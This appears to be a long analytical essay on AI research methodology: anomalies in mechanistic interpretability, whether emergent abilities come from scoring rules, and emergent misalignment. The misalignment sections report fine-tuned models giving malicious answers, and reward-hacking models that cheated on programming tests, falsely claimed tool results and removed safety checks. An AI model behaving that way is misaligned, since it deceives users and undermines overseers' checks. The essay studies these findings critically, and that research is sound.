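*Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* lists several anomalies. Researchers have no satisfactory definition of a feature and no general way to tell where a multidimensional feature begins and ends. Superposition does not explain why related features form particular shapes. Small dictionaries miss features, while directions in large ones break down into more specific directions. Nobody has a consistent account of representations that extend over several layers or attention heads, and results in practical applications are mixed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*,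 a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still treats absorption and disagreement between seeds as failures of sparse autoencoders.

Sharkey calls his own argument vague, and it depends on how narrowly one defines a paradigm. His list also combines two kinds of problem. Absorption and missing features are faults of sparse autoencoders and could disappear if researchers adopted another method. Multidimensional features and the shapes they form, if real, are properties of the networks themselves, so any later method would have to deal with them. Polysemantic neurons are also a property of the networks, since they caused trouble for the first wave and are still there in the second.

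Sharkey suggests parameter decomposition, which he and his colleagues are developing, as a possible way forward. It splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original parameters. The components should be as simple as possible, and each input should need as few of them as possible. He calls these components mechanisms and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates a mechanism. What counts as a feature would then depend on what the network computes, and he argues that this could in theory avoid several of the anomalies.

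He says current methods are not yet robust or scalable enough to show this in practice. Even if the components must add up to the original network, researchers could explain many small ones and be left with a large one they don't understand. They also have to decide what counts as simple, and that decision could affect the result as much as the preference for sparsity does now.

### Without the idea of a feature

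Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature. If a feature is any function of the input, every network has infinitely many, and having more features than dimensions means nothing. If a feature is a property that people can understand, the number of features depends partly on human concepts. They prefer to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the number of features in one network depend on much larger networks that may not exist.

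The superposition hypothesis compares the number of features with the number of dimensions, so researchers could not state it without the idea of a feature. They could still report that some neurons respond strongly to inputs that no short description covers. They could also report that a classifier using a few neurons can detect the phrase "social security", since anyone can check the text for the phrase without a theory of the network.

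Sparse reconstruction would also still work. Heap and colleagues found that autoencoders often reconstructed ordinary activity much better than activity produced from random input lists, even though both autoencoders could use the same number of directions. This shows that ordinary activity has structure that a few directions at a time can capture, whatever those directions are called. Randomized networks often have this structure too, so the result is little help in identifying what training adds.

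The toy model result would hold almost unchanged, since the model's features are the numbers in its input. Anyone can train it and see it recover five numbers from two when few of the five are active at once. But researchers would have to give up the claim that a language model contains a definite set of features, and with it the aim of listing them all.

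## Abrupt abilities that depend on the scoring rule

As language models get larger, their average loss falls smoothly, but on some tasks their performance stays near chance until they reach a certain size, then rises sharply. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and said that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from smaller models.

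"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" collected dozens of examples, mostly from other groups' results. On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and LaMDA models did so until about 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, a Gopher model with 7 billion parameters scored no better than guessing, while one with 280 billion did much better. Other tasks included unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 model scored at chance. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3's architecture was the cause, but PaLM, a larger model of the same general type, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters.

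Wei and colleagues didn't claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters scored above chance, while larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models did not, perhaps because PaLM had better training data.

The graphs also show few models. The Gopher family had no models between 7 and 280 billion parameters, so a gradual improvement over that fortyfold range would look like a jump.

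### Ten correct tokens in a row

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps come from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability *p*. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all ten are right, which happens with probability *p*<sup>10</sup> if the errors are independent. Counting the wrong tokens gives a very different picture:

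| Probability per token | Exact-match accuracy | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 0.006 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

For a ten-token answer, raising the per-token accuracy *p* from 0.5 to 0.7 removes two wrong tokens on average and adds less than 3 percentage points to exact-match accuracy. Raising *p* from 0.7 to 0.9 also removes two wrong tokens on average, but adds 32 points.

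Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls with model size as a power law, (*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>, where *N* is the number of parameters, *c* is a constant and α is negative. The probability of a correct token is then exp(−(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>), and accuracy on an answer of *L* tokens is exp(−*L*(*N*/*c*)<sup>α</sup>). Accuracy stays near zero for small models and then climbs steeply, even though the formula changes smoothly with *N*.

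Small test sets make the climb look even sharper. A model with *p* = 0.5 has about a 91 percent chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test, which makes it look unable to do the task. On 10,000 questions, it would get about ten right.

Schaeffer and colleagues admit that token errors are not independent. If mistakes tend to occur together, exact-match accuracy is higher than *p*<sup>10</sup> and rises less steeply. The formula therefore shows how a jump could arise, but measurements are needed to confirm that this is how an observed jump arose.

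### Rescoring arithmetic and BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped abruptly with model size. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, remove or change to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and accuracy fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

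Four models are too few to establish either a smooth curve or a jump, and the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. But the result does show that the small models had some of the ability, despite their scores of zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that included many of the original examples. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under one of two scoring rules. These were exact match and a rule that gives 1 if the model assigns the right option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92 percent figure would be more informative alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use those two rules. Still, BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so the jumps had some chance to appear under other rules.

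Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in vision models. They trained networks of different sizes to compress and reconstruct small photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as size increased. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cutoff, larger networks seemed to acquire the ability to reconstruct images suddenly. Transformers that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but appeared to jump when they had to classify a whole series correctly. These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump, but not how many published jumps arose this way. The researchers acknowledge this limit and say that language models may still have emergent abilities.

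### Multiple-choice questions

The calculation with ten tokens doesn't apply to multiple-choice tests, which require a single choice. On one question, the score jumps from 0 to 1 when the right option becomes more probable than every wrong one. But a benchmark averages many questions, so its score jumps only if many of them cross that point at about the same model size, which the scoring rule alone doesn't explain.

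Schaeffer and colleagues' main evidence here is that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared when they used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, point out that a model can lower, and so improve, its Brier score just by becoming less confident, without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random scores 0 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. If it instead gives each option a probability of 0.25, its score halves to 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75.

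This may have affected the LaMDA result. On three multiple-choice tasks, Wei and colleagues had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities. The average log probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together as the models grew, and separated only at about the size where accuracy rose. A continuous measure can therefore improve smoothly for reasons largely unrelated to the ability being tested.

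Du and colleagues plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested versions saved during training on 12 datasets. Models with the same loss did about equally well, whatever their size. On eight datasets, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU and a similar Chinese exam, plus English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

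Du and colleagues also used continuous measures for the two exams. The probability of the right answer began to rise at about the same loss, and the Brier score did not get better than 0.75 until then. This is the best evidence that some thresholds don't come from the scoring rule, although Du and colleagues did not repeat the check on the mathematics problems. Performance climbed gradually after the threshold, so the threshold is a bend in the curve.

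Their result also changes the original claim. They define an ability as emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it, so a small model trained for longer could acquire it. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and tokenizer.

A smoothly falling training loss doesn't rule out such thresholds. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) measures how much more probable a model finds a grammatical sentence than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. For most grammatical patterns, this margin and accuracy generally grew over the same part of training, while the overall loss fell smoothly. Different patterns improved at different times, so their separate improvements weren't visible in the average over all text.

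### Training runs that succeed or fail

Most graphs of ability against model size include only one training run at each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes, varying only the random seed within each size. The networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that did well on the longer numbers and a group that mostly failed.

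As size increased, the proportion of runs with over 20 percent accuracy grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Researchers who trained one network at each size could find either a jump or a fairly smooth improvement, depending on the seeds. The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, so exact-match scoring didn't create the split.

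One change with size was abrupt. No run succeeded in the smallest networks, but a group of successful runs appeared at three layers, or at two attention heads per layer when width varied instead of depth. Those sizes were well below the ones where most runs succeeded, so plotting only one run per size could easily make the minimum size for the ability look much too high.

Training many large language models from scratch would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 seeds. When MMLU questions made up 10 percent of the text, one group of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least as well as guessing. The models' MMLU losses also fell into separate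 groups, but their training losses did not. Models with 1.5 billion parameters consistently scored at least as well as guessing.

This experiment started from a trained model, so it doesn't show how much separate pretraining runs would differ. It also suggests that some jumps on MMLU come from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions. That can't fully explain the threshold Du and colleagues found, because they saw none on a reading test with a similar format but did see one on mathematics problems without answer options.

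### Whether the whole answer is right

Some researchers reply that exact match is often the right measure. In a blog post, Niroula cites Wei's point that arithmetic needs exact answers and argues that success on most interesting problems depends nonlinearly on the error per token. If the right sum is 1,380, an answer of 2,380 has only one wrong digit but is useless to someone paying a bill. Safety evaluators need to know whether a model can finish a dangerous task, so a smooth rise in the proportion of correct tokens may falsely reassure them.

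This is a good reason to keep measuring whole answers, but it doesn't contradict Schaeffer and colleagues. They accept that exact-match accuracy rises steeply but deny that the rise requires a sudden change in the model. Their formula suggests that researchers could predict the rise by measuring the probability per token in smaller models.

Abrupt gains in ability have proved hard to predict. The computer scientist Tianshi Li objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to predict which measures will jump, or when. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) reports that laws for pretraining loss are well established, but that results for particular abilities are much less conclusive. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two methods that may help. Hu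 and colleagues' PassUntil can detect progress while success rates are still so low that ordinary tests record them as zero. Snell and colleagues fine-tune small models on a task, which makes the ability appear at a smaller size, and use that shift to estimate when it will appear without fine-tuning.

### The claim that remains

Researchers still disagree about how many emergent abilities are artifacts of the scoring rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes their suddenness as contested. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) predicts that jumps will become gradual under a suitable continuous measure, and states that a break in the continuous measure itself would count against this prediction. Barez and colleagues conclude that scoring explains some cases but not all, because researchers have also seen sharp transitions in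 continuous measures and internal representations.

Those transitions occurred within single training runs, however, while Wei and colleagues compared finished models of different sizes. Induction heads can form abruptly during training in models of many sizes, so an abrupt change in one run doesn't show that an ability appears suddenly as models get larger. The scoring objection applies much less to grokking, where the held-out loss, a continuous measure, also falls late in training.

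Researchers can no longer infer a discontinuity in a model from a jump in its score. The narrower claim that the score rises sharply still holds for particular tasks, model families and scoring rules. Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced one such rise before they rescored the answers. Both sides can accept the narrower claim if it specifies the scoring rule.

Applying Bogen and Woodward's test for an artifact in 2022 would have required a second measure, because nearly all the evidence came from a few scoring rules. Testing five model families did not provide one, since the same rules were used for all of them. Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with rules that give partial credit, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. But Schaeffer and colleagues later showed in simulations that scores under these rules also change steeply as the error per token changes. BLEU, for example,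 can give zero to an answer that shares no sequence of four words with the reference answer. The different scoring rules therefore shared a likely source of error, as did the sparks and glowing screens in the N-ray experiments.

In a 2022 appendix, Wei and colleagues reported the more independent measure, the loss on the right answers, for six tasks. Among small LaMDA models, this loss improved with size even while scores stayed flat, which showed that the models were making progress on the tasks. On the three tasks that required the model to write an answer, the loss also began to improve faster at about the size where the score jumped.

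## Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

Scoring also matters in a case from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o (trained it further on a small, specialized data set) to write insecure computer code. They reported that it then gave malicious answers to everyday questions. "Emergent" here means that nobody trained the model to misbehave so broadly. It doesn't refer to a sudden change as models get larger.

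Owain Evans, the paper's senior author, told Filan (2025) that the group found the effect by accident while studying whether models can describe their own behaviour. A model trained on insecure code rated itself as poorly aligned, so Betley asked it open-ended questions to see whether the rating was accurate. Evans was sceptical at first and wondered whether the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

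Before publishing, the group ran a small survey asking AI and safety researchers to predict the result, and the respondents did not expect it. Evans later told Qureshi (2026), in an interview for 80,000 Hours, that he knew of no theory or argument that had predicted it. A small survey can't show that nobody could have predicted the result, but it is better evidence of surprise than researchers' recollections after they know the answer. Unlike neutral currents, which physicists had a theory of before they had data, this result was observed before there was a theory of it.

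### The insecure-code experiment

The training set had 6,000 requests for code. Each answer contained a security flaw that the assistant did not mention, so a beginner might have used the code without noticing the flaw. Betley and colleagues then asked the fine-tuned GPT-4o questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. It sometimes named leading Nazis and sometimes Gandhi and Martin Luther King. The original GPT-4o gave essentially no malicious answers in thousands of samples.

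On a preregistered set of questions, about 6 percent of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned. On eight questions selected because they produced many such answers, the figure was about 20 percent. This selection is reasonable for studying the effect closely, but it exaggerates how common the effect is.

Betley and colleagues compared this model with several controls. One was trained on nearly identical requests answered with secure code, and at most 1 or 2 percent of its answers were misaligned. Evans thinks these few may occur because narrow training makes answers to unfamiliar questions slightly more random. In another control, the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching, and the model did not become broadly misaligned. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough by themselves to cause broad misalignment, and the assistant's hiding them from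 the user also seemed to matter.

The researchers also tested a model fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, which others might have confused with their insecure-code model. It rarely gave malicious answers to the open-ended questions, and it complied with harmful requests much more often than the insecure-code model did.

A later result narrows the conclusion from the teaching control. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the teaching data. It looked aligned on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers when the prompts included cues from training, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The original test had no such cues, so it could not have detected misalignment that depends on them.

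Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o trained on a mixture with 90 percent insecure code gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. The rate was 25 percent when the model was told to format its answer as Python code. The standard questions can therefore miss a broad effect of training.

### Other data and other models

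Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to wrong advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on wrong advice about cars, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to a user who needed money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect. Every set of wrong advice caused more misalignment than insecure code did, and subtly wrong advice caused slightly more than obviously wrong advice.

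Wang and colleagues also describe work by Edward Turner and colleagues (2025), who used models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A model with 14 billion parameters could give misaligned answers 40 percent of the time while 99 percent of its answers were coherent. Turner's group trained the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they found the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and could produce it by training only a very small set of added parameters.

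Others have used the same three data sets. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found fairly high rates in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found a much lower rate in a model more than ten times as large:

| Model | Narrow training | Test | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
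| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Preregistered questions | about 6% |
| GPT-4o | Insecure code | Eight selected questions | about 20% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Three kinds of bad advice | 168 questions | 26.8–34.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | Three kinds of bad advice | Nine questions | 38.9–50.7% |
| Olmo 3.1, 32 billion parameters | Bad medical advice | Betley's questions | 4.5% |

The two Qwen rows come from the same models, so the questions alone can move the rate by more than ten percentage points. The figures also come from different judges with different thresholds, so it is unwise to rank the models by them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) avoids comparing even its own rates when they come from different question sets and scoring runs.

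Some narrow data sets have little or no broad effect. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on human-written data, including wrong solutions to mathematics problems and vulnerable code from public projects. The model gave misaligned answers only once it had also become incoherent. Among versions that were still coherent, the rate of such answers was below 1 percent for every data set. In the original study, Betley and colleagues also trained models to output numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and saw misalignment only when the test resembled the training data.

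### Reinforcement learning and reward hacking

All of these experiments trained models to imitate written answers. In many of them, another language model had written those answers after being told to answer incorrectly, so the fine-tuned model might have copied traces of malice in the text. Wang and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. They rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers in four areas. It still became misaligned in many of them, although a score contains much less information than a written answer. The effect is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the text in the training examples.

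Results are more mixed for reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how training scores its work. Wang and colleagues studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests about 80 percent of the time. It scored 0 percent on their main misalignment test, but it was more likely than a model that didn't cheat to claim results from tools it could not use and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task.

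In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported broad misalignment in a model that learned to cheat in the company's real coding environments. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes that effect as strong and consistent, but in its own experiments a model learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. One difference is that Anthropic had also trained its model on synthetic documents, text written to teach a model something before reinforcement learning begins.

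*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports an independent replication in a simple public environment, averaged over four or five training runs per setting. It suggests that such documents aren't necessary, because reward hacking also increased misalignment in a setting that used prompts instead. In the setting with documents, misalignment was already higher before any cheating began, mainly on one test of whether the model would disrupt monitoring. Those documents were meant to prevent misalignment, so we may not learn much about Anthropic's from them, but the result shows why a study needs to measure misalignment after introducing the documents and before the cheating begins.

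Telling a model during training that cheating is allowed reduced the spread of misalignment in *Shallow Beliefs*, as it had in Anthropic's work. The teaching control in the original study worked similarly, by making the same output acceptable. But when Dubiński and colleagues used this method in fine-tuning, prompts that resembled the permission still produced misaligned answers.

### Explanations of the spread

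Evans suggests that the effect comes from a change in the character the model portrays. Before fine-tuning, the model gives hidden security flaws a low probability because they don't suit a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning has to raise that probability, and one way is to make the assistant more malicious in general. Once the model reliably writes insecure code, further training changes it little, which may be why it still behaves well most of the time.

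Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder. From the autoencoder's 2.1 million directions, they picked 1,000 that became more active after training on wrong advice, then narrowed these to the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. The direction with the strongest effect was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment.

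These interventions are good evidence that the direction affects behaviour, whatever it represents. Its name depends on how people read the text that activates it, and several of the other nine directions concern sarcasm or fiction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* extracts a small set of persona directions from a model before any fine-tuning, which avoids defining the persona by the misbehaviour it is supposed to explain.

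Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) proposed that different misaligned models share one direction. They calculated each model's direction by subtracting its average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones, and the directions were very similar for models trained on different data. Removing the direction found in one model made others more aligned. Haseeb and Tahir identified the five attention heads that contributed most to the misaligned direction in each of their three models, and found that three of the heads were the same in all of them. Replacing the outputs of a model's top five heads with those of the original model cut misaligned answers from 51 to 13 percent after financial training, but only from 39 to 23 percent after medical training.

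Li and colleagues show that this agreement has limits. Models trained on medical and financial advice had similar directions (cosine 0.77), but the medical direction was almost unrelated to the one from insecure code (cosine −0.04). Removing its own direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 percent. Removing the direction from the insecure-code model raised them to 15.3 percent. Haseeb and Tahir's finding of shared heads doesn't contradict this, because they used only advice data.

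In 2026, Soligo and colleagues argued that general misalignment is easier for training to reach than misalignment on one task. They looked for narrow solutions by penalising changes to the model's original output probabilities. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule instead. None of their good runs fit the training data equally well while being more aligned on other questions. This supports the idea that ordinary training tends towards the general solution, though other training methods might find a narrow one.

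That tendency changed easily in the mixing experiments. When a tenth of the training data was ordinary conversation, GPT-4o misbehaved mostly on prompts that looked like code. The general solution may be easier only when nothing in the training data separates the bad behaviour from the model's other behaviour.

Li and colleagues explain the spread by similarity. They used the original model's internal activity to measure how far each test prompt was from the centre of the training prompts. The fine-tuned model gave more malicious answers to closer prompts, and the correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and data set. They averaged prompts in groups of up to 20 and chose the layer that worked best, so predictions for single prompts would probably be less accurate. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing its content reduced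 misaligned answers by about half on average.

They take this as evidence against the persona account, because models told to act evil showed no consistent relation to distance. The result does count against a complete switch to an evil character. But a character that appears mostly in familiar contexts would produce the same pattern, and Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn such conditional personas. Distance also predicts where the malicious answers will occur, but it does not explain why training on hidden security flaws produces praise for Nazis instead of, say, careless answers.

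In 2025, researchers described narrow training as making a model broadly misaligned. There is now good evidence that the effect is uneven, depends on the form of the data and can be limited to prompts that contain certain cues. Researchers also need to be careful about calling prompts "unrelated", because prompts that seem unrelated to a person may be close together in the model's internal activity. The original difference between models trained on secure and insecure code still holds.

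### What the scorer counts

The rate of misaligned answers depends on a judge, usually another language model, that scores each answer for alignment and coherence from 0 to 100. Betley and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if its alignment score is below 30 and its coherence score is at least 50. Haseeb and Tahir require a coherence score of at least 70, so an answer that scores 25 for alignment and 60 for coherence would count as misaligned in the first study but not in the second.

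The studies also define misalignment differently. Wang and colleagues count malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere wish for more power. Counting that wish would give a higher rate for the same answers. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) found a large difference between two rubrics applied to the same answers. Its main rubric, which scores whether an answer shows the trained persona, gave rates of up to 98 percent, while Betley's rubric gave at most about 25 percent.

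The relation between behaviour inside and outside the training domain was still similar under both rubrics. A comparison between two models can therefore be sound even when the absolute rates mean little, as long as both are scored with the same rubric.

Li and colleagues compared their judge's scores with people's scores on 200 answers and found a correlation of about 0.6, roughly the same as between different judge models. They consider this reliable. A correlation of that size is good enough for comparing averages over many answers if the judge's errors are random, but it leaves most of the variation in people's scores unexplained. It also wouldn't reveal a bias that people and models share, such as treating a dark joke as a sincere threat. Wang and colleagues reduced this risk by reading high-scoring answers from every model they called misaligned and confirming that most of those answers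 were misaligned.

The judge can also lack information. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found that a judge may call a one-letter answer incoherent when it isn't given the earlier question. The paper's benchmark scores behaviours such as deception and flattery separately. For deception, it gives the judge the fact that the model should not contradict, so the score depends less on the judge's own idea of misalignment.

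Malice scores can depend even on the exact wording of a question. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of Betley's eight questions, which hardly changed their meaning. The average score for malice then varied by 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. With so few questions, a difference between two models could partly reflect how each responds to a particular phrasing.

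Agreement between judges with similar rubrics is weak evidence against an artifact, so measures that don't need a judge are valuable. Betley and colleagues found that their misaligned models did worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that others have scored as multiple choice. Haseeb and Tahir compared the probabilities of prewritten malicious and harmless answers. In each of their three models, fine-tuning raised the probability of the malicious answer relative to the harmless one on nine of ten questions they had not used to find the direction. But their medical model had written all the answers, and they had selected the pairs partly for alignment, so this measure isn't fully independent of a judge.

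Someone who rejected the word "misaligned" could instead count how often each model names Nazis as dinner guests. The count would miss most of the behaviour, but it would detect a difference between the models without requiring a rubric or an opinion about their aims.

### Incoherence and role-play

Critics offer two explanations for the malicious answers that don't attribute bad aims to the model. One is that fine-tuning has damaged the model, so its answers are partly random. Results like Turner's, in which 40 percent of answers were misaligned and 99 percent were coherent, count against this if "incoherent" means garbled. The insecure-code model also lost little accuracy on a broad exam of general knowledge.

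Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, tested for a different kind of incoherence. They asked each model the same question 20 times, and a judge grouped the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. From the share *p* of answers in each group they calculated the entropy

*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*.

If all 20 answers agree, *H* is 0. If they split evenly between two positions, *H* is 0.69 and the effective number of positions, *e*<sup>*H*</sup>, is 2. With 19 answers on one side and one on the other, the effective number is about 1.2.

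On 175 clear questions, ordinary models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged an *H* of 0.06, or about 1.06 effective positions. Narrow fine-tuning raised *H* by 0.10 to 0.85, and the largest increase more than doubled the effective number of positions. A GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code described five incompatible identities in 20 answers about who it was. A model trained on innocent facts that together match Hitler's biography often answered "Who are you?" as Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" It seems to bring up Hitler in many contexts without consistently playing him.

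This inconsistency is the best evidence against treating the models as agents with settled aims. But the insecure-code model also scored 16 points lower on school mathematics, so general damage may explain part of its inconsistency. Training on answers with more reasoning made it more consistent, though still much less so than ordinary models. Graham and colleagues also tested models that had learned only a political slant on economics, and these were inconsistent too. Inconsistency therefore seems to come from narrow training in general, not specifically from training on harmful material.

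On the other reading, the model is playing a part, as it would if a user asked it to write a villain's lines. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) tested this by challenging models on false claims. Models with emergent misalignment defended the claims and reasoned from them far more often than aligned models. A model fine-tuned to portray historical figures defended beliefs from their era only about 14 percent of the time. Internal measures of what the misaligned models treated as true also shifted more than in role-play.

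This result is compatible with the one from Graham and colleagues, because a model could defend a claim throughout one conversation and contradict it in the next. The misaligned answers seem to be more than a superficial performance, but they don't form one stable character.

### A change in answers and a change in aims

Narrow training changes a model's answers to questions outside the training domain. This weakest version of the finding is well established but not very surprising, since even training on secure code may have had a small effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that harmless data can also sometimes cause misalignment in open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

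Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws or on wrong advice makes it give malicious answers to other questions more often than fine-tuning it on harmless data of the same form (secure code or correct advice). Several groups have found this with different models, data and judges, and the finding holds whether the cause is a persona, a shared direction or similarity to the training data. It applies to particular models and questions, and the size of the effect varies widely.

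The claim that the model has acquired bad aims is much stronger. Evans points out that the open-ended questions can't settle it, because a model with consistently bad aims might hide them and suggest Gandhi as a dinner guest. A rate of bad answers below 100 percent therefore doesn't rule out bad aims, but a mixture of good and bad answers can't be evidence for hidden aims either. In 2025 he also said that the tests consisted mostly of questions and had not shown that the model could carry out harmful plans. The reward-hacking experiments come closer to testing actions, since some of those models removed safety checks, but a model might do this only to complete the task it was given.

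The ease of reversing the effect also doesn't show how deeply the model has changed. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated misaligned answers by training the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which suggests a shallow change. But Dubiński and colleagues trained such models on 10,000 helpful conversations, and the models still gave misaligned answers when the prompt looked like code. To show that a model has bad aims, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same harmful goal across repeated samples and different contexts, including when doing so makes it worse at its assigned task.

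## Whether alignment arguments can rest on these phenomena

Researchers still disagree about why emergent misalignment happens, but they accept that training on insecure code makes some models give more malicious answers than training on secure code does. A developer deciding how to test a fine-tuned model might therefore rely on that comparison and ignore the dispute about personas. The same reasoning, applied more widely, suggests that part of alignment research has a footing that changes in theory can't remove:

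1. Researchers can detect phenomena without a theory that explains them.
2. When a theory changes, researchers replace the explanation and keep the phenomenon.
3. Some conclusions about alignment need only phenomena as premises.
4. Those conclusions therefore survive a change of theory.

The cases so far support the claim that detection can come before explanation. Researchers can measure held-out accuracy, or how well a model completes repeated random tokens, without explaining why the result changes during training, although these measurements still require assumptions. This isn't true of everything researchers report, since they can't count a network's features without first deciding what a feature is.

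Phenomena may not stay the same when their explanations change. A new explanation doesn't by itself remove a phenomenon, but it can expose a false assumption in how researchers described it. For example, late generalization on modular addition seemed to require regularization until Prieto and colleagues traced the failures to generalize without it to rounding errors.

The weakest step in the argument is drawing conclusions about alignment from these phenomena, because the evidence comes from models that researchers have examined and the conclusions usually concern models that nobody has examined yet.

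### What the conclusions need besides evidence

In his 2011 restatement, Woodward describes inferences from data to phenomena as having this form:

evidence + substantive empirical assumptions → conclusion.

The conclusion about lead's melting point rests on a set of thermometer readings and on assumptions, one of which is that the thermometer has no constant error. Conclusions about alignment likewise rest on a finding about certain models and on assumptions, one of which is nearly always that the finding extends to a more capable model. Someone can consistently accept every experiment on today's models and deny this assumption.

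Finding a phenomenon in every model tested doesn't establish that a more capable model will show it. Suppose researchers test ten models and find it in all of them. Even if the ten were a random sample of some population of models, 26 percent of that population could lack the phenomenon, because ten successes in a row would still have a probability of 0.74<sup>10</sup>, or about 5 percent. A more capable model also isn't a random draw from that population, because its developers designed it to differ from earlier ones.

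So phenomena alone are not enough to support any conclusion about a future model. The argument has to be that phenomena and further assumptions can support some conclusions without an explanatory theory. How plausible this is depends on the conclusion.

### Testing during training

Some abilities form abruptly during training, as induction heads did in small transformers. Abruptness alone doesn't justify testing models during training as well as afterwards, because a test at the end will detect an ability that formed suddenly and persisted.

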